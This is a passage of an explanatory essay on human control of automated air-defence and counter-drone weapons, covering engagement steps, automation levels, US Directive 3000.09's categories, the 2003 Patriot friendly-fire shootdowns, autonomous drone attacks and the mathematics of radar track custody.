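# Human control of automated weapon engagements: track custody, weapon pairing and operator workload

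## How an air-defence engagement runs and what the operator does

An air-defence system combines sensors, computers and weapons to find objects in the air, identify the dangerous ones, and destroy or disable those before they reach whatever it protects. Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 such systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and divided the typical one into four parts: radars that search and track, a command module that processes the radar data and plots possible interception points, launchers, and interceptors, which may be missiles or bullets. Well-known examples are the American Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies fit to warships. Counter-drone systems do the same job against small unmanned aircraft and often add jammers or nets. At least 89 states operate air defences.

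In almost all air-defence systems, an operator sits at a console. The computers do most of the detecting and tracking of targets, recommend a weapon, and in some modes fire unless the operator stops them. Whether the operator decides anything depends on what information reaches the console, how much time is left, and which steps the computers have already completed.

### One object, from first echo to last check

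In a hypothetical case, a radar at an airbase detects an object 60 kilometres away, closing at 200 metres per second. At that speed, it would arrive in 300 seconds. In that time, the crew and the machine build a picture of the airspace, classify and identify every track, evaluate the threat to the defended sites, and control the units that fire. The U.S. Army (2020) calls this work "engagement operations" in its air-defence manual.

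Detection is mostly automated. Radar gives range, direction and speed, but small drones are hard to pick out by radar alone, so defenders add cameras to confirm them by sight and heat, microphones to pick up motor and propeller noise, and receivers to detect the radio signals that steer them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an account of a US counter-drone handbook of June 2026, lists these sensors and repeats the handbook's warning that no single one is enough. The operator sees a new symbol on a screen and interprets it using information the sensors lack, such as when a friendly patrol is due back.

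The computer then links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one detected object's estimated position, speed and course, and any identity given to it. Units share tracks over data links. The best known is Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network that NATO aircraft, ships and ground batteries use to exchange tracks in near real time. The symbol on the airbase screen may therefore come from another unit's radar. It may also represent several aircraft, because US doctrine lets one data-link track, with a number attached, stand for a whole formation. The operator checks whether the track behaves plausibly and still follows the original object.

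People in the field speak of "custody" of both tracks and weapons, which can cause confusion. *Track custody* is a clearer term for continuous, justified confidence that a track still refers to the same physical object. Custody of a weapon, meaning charge of it, is better called *operator authority*, which is the power and duty of a person at the system to permit, refuse or stop an engagement. An operator can have full authority to fire without good grounds for believing that the track still refers to the aircraft someone identified two minutes ago.

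The next step is identification, which means judging whether a tracked object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The quickest automated method is IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence proves much less because a friend with a broken transponder and an enemy bomber may both stay silent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US joint doctrine, lists IFF as one of several methods. Some of the others also use physical evidence, such as a visual sighting or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report of position. "Procedural" identification uses behaviour. Planners set routes, heights and times, and a track that keeps to them counts as friendly, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if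 nothing else identifies it. Crews may even extend one aircraft's identity to others in its formation. The doctrine describes this as "guilt by association" and treats it as a risk because it could lead crews to shoot friends or spare enemies.

Suppose the object near the airbase gives no IFF reply and flies outside every approved route. The machine displays it as unknown or proposes classifying it as hostile. The operator can query the track, call a neighbouring unit or ask a controller whether anyone is missing an aircraft, and then keeps or changes the proposed identity.

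Telling friend from foe is harder with drones, because many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look much like the enemy's, or exactly like them. The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) lists four steps for assessing them: detect that something is there, classify it (one drone, a group or a swarm), recognise its type (fixed wing or rotary), and identify its make and model. A system can complete all four without establishing whose drone it is, because both sides may fly the same commercial model. The operator or a leader has to make the friend-or-foe assessment by combining the system's output with intelligence and knowledge of what friendly forces are flying.

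People also misidentify aircraft when no automatic mode is involved. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. US Central Command declined to comment on that during the investigation.

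Once the track has an identity, the command module ranks it against the others by its path and speed and by priorities that people programmed long before the radar detected it. Setting those priorities takes a good deal of human judgement. Under US doctrine, staff assess how critical and vulnerable each site is and how likely the enemy is to attack it, and the joint force commander approves the resulting list of defended assets. The operator sees the ranking and has to notice anything it leaves out, such as a fuel convoy that parked by the runway that morning.

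Pairing means assigning a particular weapon to a particular target. The machine calculates which launchers can reach the target and recommends one, and the operator accepts it or picks another. Against a drone, the options may include jamming its control link, feeding it false navigation signals or catching it in a net. The 2026 handbook puts physical destruction last because it carries the greatest risk of collateral damage. Preparing a weapon also needs its own permission, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call commit authority. They say it covers sending a fighter towards a track or having a battery aim at it, but not firing.

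That permission is called engagement authority, and its use is governed by rules of engagement and the chain of command. Rules of engagement are directives from a competent military authority on when forces may start or continue to fight. The chain of command determines who may apply them. In a US operation, the joint force commander normally delegates engagement authority to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it further to regional or sector commanders. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) describes the general principle as centralised control with decentralised execution.

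When a counter-drone crew may fire depends largely on the weapons control order in force. Under "weapons hold" the crew may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a higher command. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at drones it recognises as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any drone it has not positively recognised as friendly. A change from tight to free therefore allows the crew to fire at every unidentified drone on the screen.

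How far down the chain of command to delegate engagement authority is a dilemma. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working with the Patriot, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to engage, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots but was unworkable against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a distant headquarters can answer. Counter-drone planners now lean towards delegating authority, and the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook* stresses giving troops the training and permissions to respond in real time.

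If the airbase operator authorises the shot, the machine launches and guides the interceptor. On the Patriot, the operator can still abort the missile in flight, but this helps only if new information arrives in those seconds and somebody notices it. With a gun, the operator cannot stop the rounds once they are fired. Afterwards the sensors keep following the target, the display shows whether it has broken up or is still coming, and the operator decides whether to fire again. Other batteries watch the same result to judge whether they need to act.

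### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons usually describe the human role with reference to a loop: observe, orient, decide, act, a cycle that the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. A person *in the loop* takes an active part, and the weapon waits for that person. A person *on the loop* supervises while the machine proceeds, and can step in. With the person *out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks with no human involvement in the particular case. Bode and Watts adapt a finer scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

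| What the human does | Label |
|---|---|
| Deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop |
| Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop |
| Approves or refuses a target that a program has selected | On the loop |
| Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | On the loop |
| Takes no part | Out of the loop |

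Writers label the third row differently. Hawley describes the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which the system does not fire until the operator authorises it, as in-the-loop. On the scale above, an operator who approves a machine-selected target is on the loop. Yet Bode and Watts themselves, describing the stages of an engagement, place an operator who must approve weapons release in the loop. These usages attach the label to different steps, one to selecting the target and another to releasing the weapon, so I would not quite call any of them a mistake.

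Some systems, including the Patriot, can assign identities automatically. In their joint doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this reduces workload and add in brackets "no man in the loop", referring only to the identification step. A person may still authorise the shot and would be in the loop by the usual definition, even if no one has checked that the target is hostile. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that automatic identification can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians.

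The second Patriot accident of 2003 shows that a launch can depend on a human action without the person knowing that the action is a decision to fire. After the first accident, in which a battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews put the launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. But only the standby setting had been preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired. The missile found no ballistic missile, homed on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

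Bode and Watts point out that when a system runs at machine speed, an operator whose approval is required has, in practice, only a limited time to veto the engagement.

### A fast machine and an answerable person

Air defence supplies most of the evidence on these questions because it automated early, when aircraft and missiles became too fast for people to work out firing solutions by hand. The Phalanx entered service around the end of the 1970s and the Patriot in 1984. Investigators have also publicly examined air defence's failures, including an American cruiser's destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. As a result, much more is known about what operators did when things went wrong than about what they did when they refused a bad shot. Counter-drone work adds newer experience with larger numbers of targets. According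 to the 2026 handbook, Shahed-136 attack drones made up 66% of Iran's counterattack operations between 28 February and 9 March of that year.

Most of these weapons exist to stop munitions, and some critics of autonomous weapons have objected to them less for that reason. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within acceptable human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. This reasoning has some merit, since a missile diving at a ship has no crew and no rights, its path is strong evidence of what it is, and waiting may mean losing the ship. The case for letting a machine fire at incoming rockets does not extend to attacks on people, whose lawfulness can depend on whether the person is a fighter or a civilian, or is trying to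 surrender. Speed and course cannot settle those questions, and an attacker can often wait.

Air-defence weapons can still kill people whom their operators did not intend to hit. The defenders who shot down Iran Air 655 meant to hit something else, but it was an airliner, and its passengers were killed. Some defensive weapons can also be used against people deliberately. The Russian exporter of the AK-630M-2, a ship's defensive gun, also advertises it for use against exposed troops on shore.

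The airbase operator had 300 seconds for one object. If ten objects arrive together, the operator has 30 seconds for each, before subtracting the interceptors' flying time, while the machine can process all ten at once. Having less time for each object does not reduce human responsibility. U.S. Army commanders may not delegate their responsibility for their units' ability to perform, and after the F-18 loss an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was plainly hindsight, because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

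The official position in 2026 is that artificial intelligence sorts and flags while people decide what to engage. Hawley's experience suggests that this can mean little in practice. He writes that officials have confidently claimed "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the console. An operator who has too many tracks to assess in the seconds available can authorise every engagement without judging any of them, and the log will still record each one as a human decision.

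## Semi-automatic, automatic and supervised modes

An overloaded operator will sometimes do nothing about a track, and the system's mode then determines whether it fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator consents, so a minute's distraction can let an enemy missile through. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement, so the same distraction can lead to a friendly pilot's death.

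Lecture slides on the Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) use the terms "management by consent" for semi-automatic mode and "management by exception" for automatic mode. According to the slides, automatic mode is faster but leaves less of the thinking to the crew.

Whether firing or holding fire is the better default depends on how likely a track is to be hostile and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose nobody has time to judge a track. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *L* the loss if a hostile object gets through, and *F* the loss if the system shoots down a friend. If every shot hits, the expected loss is *pL* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing. Firing is the better default when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*L*. At *p* = 0.9, firing is better if *F* is less than nine times *L*. At *p* = 0.5, it is better only if *F* is less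 than *L*. Commanders have to estimate *p* before the battle, when they choose the mode.

### A level for each step

Engineers had been grading the space between manual and automatic control since well before the Patriot entered service. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows:

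| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
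| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Moving from consent (level 5) to a veto (level 6) is only one step on the scale, but the system then engages if the operator does not respond, instead of holding fire.

A single level of automation also describes an engagement poorly, because an engagement contains several decisions. Parasuraman and his colleagues divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, with a separate level for each stage. They supported high automation much more readily in the first two stages than in the choice of action when a mistake would have serious consequences.

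Patriot crews set identification to manual or automatic separately from the engagement mode, which gives four combinations. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, the computer labels objects as hostile and a person must authorise every shot at them. With manual identification and automatic engagement, a person decides what each object is and the computer fires on the basis of that decision. The second crew may well exercise more judgement about who dies, even though it never presses a button to fire.

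Other weapons also automate some tasks and leave others to the operator. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), a companion to their study of human control, describes the British Rapier missile system, whose radar automatically sorts friends from enemies. The operator then finds the target through a telescope and uses a joystick to hold the crosshairs on it while the missile flies. The Phalanx's level of automation depends on the target. Its computer can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without help and then move to the next one, but in early examples of one upgraded version a person had to point the gun at small boats.

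### What US policy counts as autonomous

US policy asks a narrower question than the ten-level scale does: who selects the target? The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines three terms:

- An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
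- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Supervised weapons are thus a kind of autonomous weapon, not a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can also be highly automated. It may find, track, identify and rank targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may select a group instead of a single object, but the group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class such as any tank of a certain model.

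The third weapon to compare with the Patriot and the Phalanx is Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original version of the directive, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). Two of them have confusingly similar names. In "Auto SM" the computer does most of the work but a person must still act to fire. In "Auto-Special" the ship launches without asking, and the crew can intervene. Going by the directive's wording, the settings line up like this:

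| System and setting | If the operator does nothing | How the weapon is functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Phalanx, manual | Holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx, automatic | Fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |

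The last column describes how the weapon functions in a given mode, which can differ from its formal category. A crew can change the mode in a moment, but the category applies to the weapon with all its modes. The U.S. Department of Defense classifies a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon system, so a Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode is operating an autonomous weapon system in a semi-autonomous way. The category determines, among other things, which approvals the weapon needs.

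A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its category implies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. If so, militaries operate the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could be autonomous.

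The directive's wording allows this because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select its own targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select its own targets but is intended to engage only the operator's fits both definitions. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. That is a fair reading of the policy, but an awkward one, because a change of orders or of a software setting could move the drone from one category to the other with no difference visible from outside.

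Even in manual mode, which is supposed to be safer, a person can authorise a shot without choosing what the gun hits. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E aircraft that was towing a practice target. The gun had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it. According to Watts and Bode, a review board concluded that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear.

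### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the engagement logic in the Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system that was briefly operational in the 1970s. Safeguard was built for very different conditions. It was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost anything on its radar would have been hostile and a miss could have led to the destruction of a city, so both *p* and *L* were about as high as they can get.

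The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for semi-automatic operation. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In Hawley's view, the Army became complacent after the war and began to rely on automatic mode.

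The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design made sense for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

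When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a low error rate can make a large share of the computer's targets friendly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly flights cross the radar's view. If the computer recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will label 14 objects as missiles, and four of them, nearly three in ten, will be friendly. In the real case, two of 11 engagements were against friendly targets, a fratricide rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

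Late on 22 March 2003 (early on the 23rd in Kuwait), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base as the second of a pair. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but it could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for such a missile, and a symbol on the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

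The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The battery's interrogator for encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer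 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

According to the inquiry, the computer used the absence of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. When the crew checked IFF and got no reply, they were therefore rechecking something the computer had already taken into account. The result would have felt like confirmation but added little evidence.

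The public evidence does not quite support the Tornado's frequent use as an example of a machine firing on its own. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile and did not state which engagement mode the battery was in. Its list of causes includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation", but this refers to the missing links with headquarters. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had fired within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The accident is better evidence about the limits of consent than about automatic fire, because the crew had a minute to decide and almost everything they could see wrongly indicated a threat.

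The second accident happened on 2 April. The batteries were in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, an arrangement commanders had introduced after the Tornado accident to allow a second look before launch. Two US Navy F-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, when the false missile track appeared. The tactical director ordered the launchers made ready, which triggered the launch that destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot.

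In automatic mode, the Patriot launches when a track meets its criteria and a launcher is ready. The false track had met the first condition, and the director's order met the second. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the director wanted, because the system would still have waited for someone to authorise the shot. Commanders had in effect used launcher readiness, a maintenance-like setting, as the consent step, so an order to make a launcher ready also gave consent to fire.

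Accounts differ about where the false track came from. Hawley blames electromagnetic interference. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, which cites Central Command's summary, the battery mistook the jet for a missile, and the coordination centre above it then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. In Hawley's account, the order to make the launchers ready released the shot, and Central Command's version does not contradict this.

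Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call this kind of error *mode confusion*. An operator acts while mistaken about which mode a system is in, or about what the action will do in that mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. More vigilance would not necessarily have helped, because a director can watch the track closely, give a sensible order and still cause a launch if the order has different effects in different modes. The Aegis label "Auto SM" could lead to the opposite mistake, since a newcomer could easily take it to mean that the ship will fire by itself.

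Hawley's broader complaint is that automatic mode was mostly all-or-none. It had few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators could influence the engagement logic while it was running. Patriot crews could change the mode, put launchers on standby or abort a missile in flight. But changing the mode or putting launchers on standby affected every track at once, including the real missiles, and an abort came after the launch. None of these controls let an operator keep the system defending against ballistic missiles while leaving one doubtful track alone. The standby order looks like an attempt to improvise a leverage point that the designers had not supplied.

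In Scharre's account of Aegis, a ship's officers write rules in advance that apply different degrees of automation to different kinds of threat, so the crew can allow automatic fire at one class of track and require consent for another. Each extra rule is one more thing to remember under attack and one more source of mode confusion. The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended that the Patriot move in this direction, with more operator oversight and control of major system actions, and accepted that this would require new software, displays and training.

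### Lost links, chosen areas and short vetoes

The definitions are easy to apply to a battery with a crew beside it. They are harder to apply to drones that fly beyond their operators' control, and to systems that give operators too little time to veto an engagement.

#### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator selects a truck on a video feed and commits a drone to attack it. Jamming then cuts the link, so nobody can stop the drone, which continues to the truck by matching images from its camera. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The definition expressly allows a weapon to home in on a selected target and does not require that anyone be able to stop the attack.

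According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, although operators mostly flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones' software could adjust their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

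An attack counts as semi-autonomous only while the drone is still pursuing what the operator selected. If the truck drives under a bridge and the drone picks up a similar one on the other side, the drone has in practice selected a new target. Just Security describes a similar problem with groups. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The formation was a specific target group when the commander chose it, but "tanks in the area where the formation used to be" looks much more like a general class. The directive does not settle the point. The stricter answer seems better, because otherwise a commander could turn almost any search into a semi-autonomous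 attack by naming a group that has since dissolved.

#### A weapon sent to an area

In 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a battlefield test conducted about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising a New Scientist report, describes ten quadcopters that flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026).

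This was an autonomous weapon system under the US definitions, because a person chose only the area and the drones selected which people to attack there. The best counterargument is that whoever chose the area had already judged that everyone in it was an enemy soldier, much as an artillery officer does before shelling a trench line. That judgement matters for whether the attack was lawful, and at an active front it may have been correct, but it does not make "everyone in this field" a discrete group that an operator has selected, because the operator did not know who would be there. If a medic or a surrendering soldier had walked in after the launch, the instruction would have covered them too.

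The account rests largely on the manufacturer's word, and it describes a single test. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that for now requires a person only at the last step. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the same definition. Unlike the Bakhmut drones, which killed people, the Harpy targets equipment. Its operators select a type of target, and the drone picks the individual radar.

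A Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a more borderline case. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators programmed a small winged drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage.

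Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target, and on that reading the drone was autonomous. If they had instead chosen the tanks at one particular station and used the software only to find them on arrival, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, like the one that lost its link on the way to a truck. The same camera and code could serve either plan, and under both the civilians would have died without being selected as targets. This classification therefore shows who chose the intended target, but not who controlled the harm.

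#### A three-second veto

An automatic gun may display its chosen target and fire three seconds later unless an operator presses stop. This gun is at level 6 on the ten-level scale. Whether it is an operator-supervised weapon under the directive depends on whether the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Suppose the operator needs one second to notice the alert, three to read the track's height and speed, two to query IFF and see the reply, and one to press the button. The whole sequence takes seven seconds, so the operator cannot complete the check in three. The operator can still press stop, but only by reflex or on a suspicion formed earlier. A policy of always or never pressing stop would not distinguish a missile from an airliner. The first would disarm the gun, and the second would make it fully automatic in practice.

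Time pressure of this order exists in the field. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. It is harder to establish how many fielded systems give their operators a veto that short. Watts and Bode say the French Crotale missile system leaves its operator a "time-restricted veto", but the passage they quote in support is about overriding the computer's choice of *sensor* and does not establish that the operator can veto the shot.

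A three-second veto may still satisfy the directive where the first shot can do little harm. If a gun defending a ship in empty sea starts firing at a flock of birds, an operator who stops it after one burst has prevented unacceptable damage. Under an airline route, the first burst may already do unacceptable damage, so the same veto no longer counts as supervision under the directive. Effective human control then has to come earlier, when someone decides whether to switch the gun to automatic, which sector it covers and how long it stays on.

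## Track custody: knowing that the target is still the same object

In every mode, a person or a computer identifies a track, and a weapon fires at it later. By then, the identification may be five seconds or ten minutes old. It still applies only if the track has followed the same object the whole time, which the operator usually cannot check directly.

Suppose a hostile and a friendly aircraft fly behind a ridge and come out on the other side half a minute later. The radar *detects* two objects before the ridge and two after it. The computer *tracks* them, drawing two smooth lines across the screen. An operator *identified* both before the ridge, using IFF and a radio call. The operator still lacks *custody*, because the computer may have joined the hostile aircraft's old line to the friendly aircraft's new echoes. The screen would then show both aircraft in the correct positions but with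 their labels swapped.

Industry uses the word "custody" more loosely. BAE Systems' *Unlocking object custody* (2025), an interview with two of the company's directors, defines it as the ability to follow important objects and know what they are without any interruption. A rotating radar cannot literally meet that standard, because it measures each object only once per turn. Custody is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree depends largely on what the computer does between measurements.

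### Predicting, gating and matching

A radar that turns once every four seconds produces a new list of echoes with each turn. Each echo has a position and perhaps a speed, but usually nothing that marks it as coming from the same aircraft as an earlier echo. Software called a tracker has to determine which echoes belong to the same aircraft and link them into a track.

The tracker first predicts where the object should be. If an object was 20 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second, it should be 19 kilometres away four seconds later, provided it has kept its course and speed. The tracker sets a region around the predicted position, called a *gate*, in which it will accept an echo as belonging to the track. The gate has to allow for error in both the radar's measurement and the prediction, since the object may have turned. If those errors have standard deviations of 50 and 120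 metres in each direction, they combine to √(50² + 120²) = 130 metres. A circular gate with a radius three times that, 390 metres, will contain the object's echo about 98.9% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. A wider gate would lose fewer objects but let in more echoes from other things.

When a single echo falls inside the gate, the tracker uses it to correct the prediction. Many trackers do this with some version of the Kalman filter, published by Rudolf Kalman in 1960, which weights the prediction and the measurement by their reliability. If the uncertainty is 120 metres in the prediction and 50 metres in the measurement, the measurement gets a weight of 120²/(50² + 120²), or 0.85, so an echo 100 metres from the predicted point moves the estimate 85 metres towards it. The uncertainty in position then falls to about 46 metres, and the cycle repeats.

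Matching is harder when gates overlap. Suppose the tracker predicts that object A will be at 0 metres along a line and object B at 300, and the radar returns echoes at 160 and 500. A simple tracker that always takes the closest pair first will give B the echo at 160, which is 140 metres from B's predicted position. The only echo left is 500 metres from A's predicted position, outside its gate, so A gets none. A tracker that compares all the pairings together would give A the echo at 160 and B the echo at 500, with errors of 160 and 200 metres, which is far more plausible. The simple tracker has probably put B's label on A's aircraft and shown B's aircraft as a new unknown.

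More elaborate trackers delay deciding which echo belongs to which track. They keep several possible matchings in memory and discard the unlikely ones as more echoes arrive. This reduces mistakes, but if the console displays only the most likely matching, the operator sees one clean line even when the odds between it and the alternative are only 55 to 45.

### How tracks fail

| Failure | What has happened | What the operator may see |
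|---|---|---|
| Dropped track | No echo has fallen in the gate for several turns, and the computer has deleted the track | The symbol vanishes, and the object may return as a new unknown |
| Swapped tracks | Two objects have passed close together and each track has continued on the other object | Two ordinary tracks carrying each other's identities |
| Duplicate track | The computer has not recognised two sets of measurements as one object | Two symbols, possibly with different identities |
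| False track | Noise, interference or clutter has produced echoes that happen to line up | An object that does not exist |
| Stale identity | The evidence behind the label is old or no longer applies | A label that looks the same as a fresh one |

Operators have some chance of noticing a dropped track because the screen changes. A duplicate track is more dangerous, since a friendly aircraft can appear once as a friend and again, slightly to one side, as an unknown that a crew might shoot at. Missiles fired at a false track can also hit a real aircraft nearby, as in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

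A swap may be the worst of these failures because nothing looks wrong. Many systems give each track a quality score, which measures the accuracy of the object's estimated position. That score can stay high after a swap because the position is still accurate, even though the track now has the wrong identity. A crew that takes a high score to mean a reliable identity will be misled.

### What a gap does to an identity

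When echoes stop arriving, the tracker "coasts", moving the symbol along the predicted path until it detects the object again. Custody weakens during this gap, and the loss can be estimated from how far the object could have moved off that path. If the object can accelerate at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, then after *t* seconds it could be anywhere in a circle of radius ½ × 20 × *t*² = 10*t*² metres around its predicted position.

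Suppose there are 0.5 other objects per square kilometre, randomly spread. The expected number of other objects in the circle, λ, is 0.5 times the circle's area in square kilometres, and the probability that there are none is e^(−λ). If the tracker resumes by picking an object in the circle at random, the overall probability that it picks the right one is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

| Gap | Radius | Expected rivals | Chance of no rival | Chance that a random pick is right |
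|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 40 m | 0.0025 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 s | 250 m | 0.098 | 91% | 95% |
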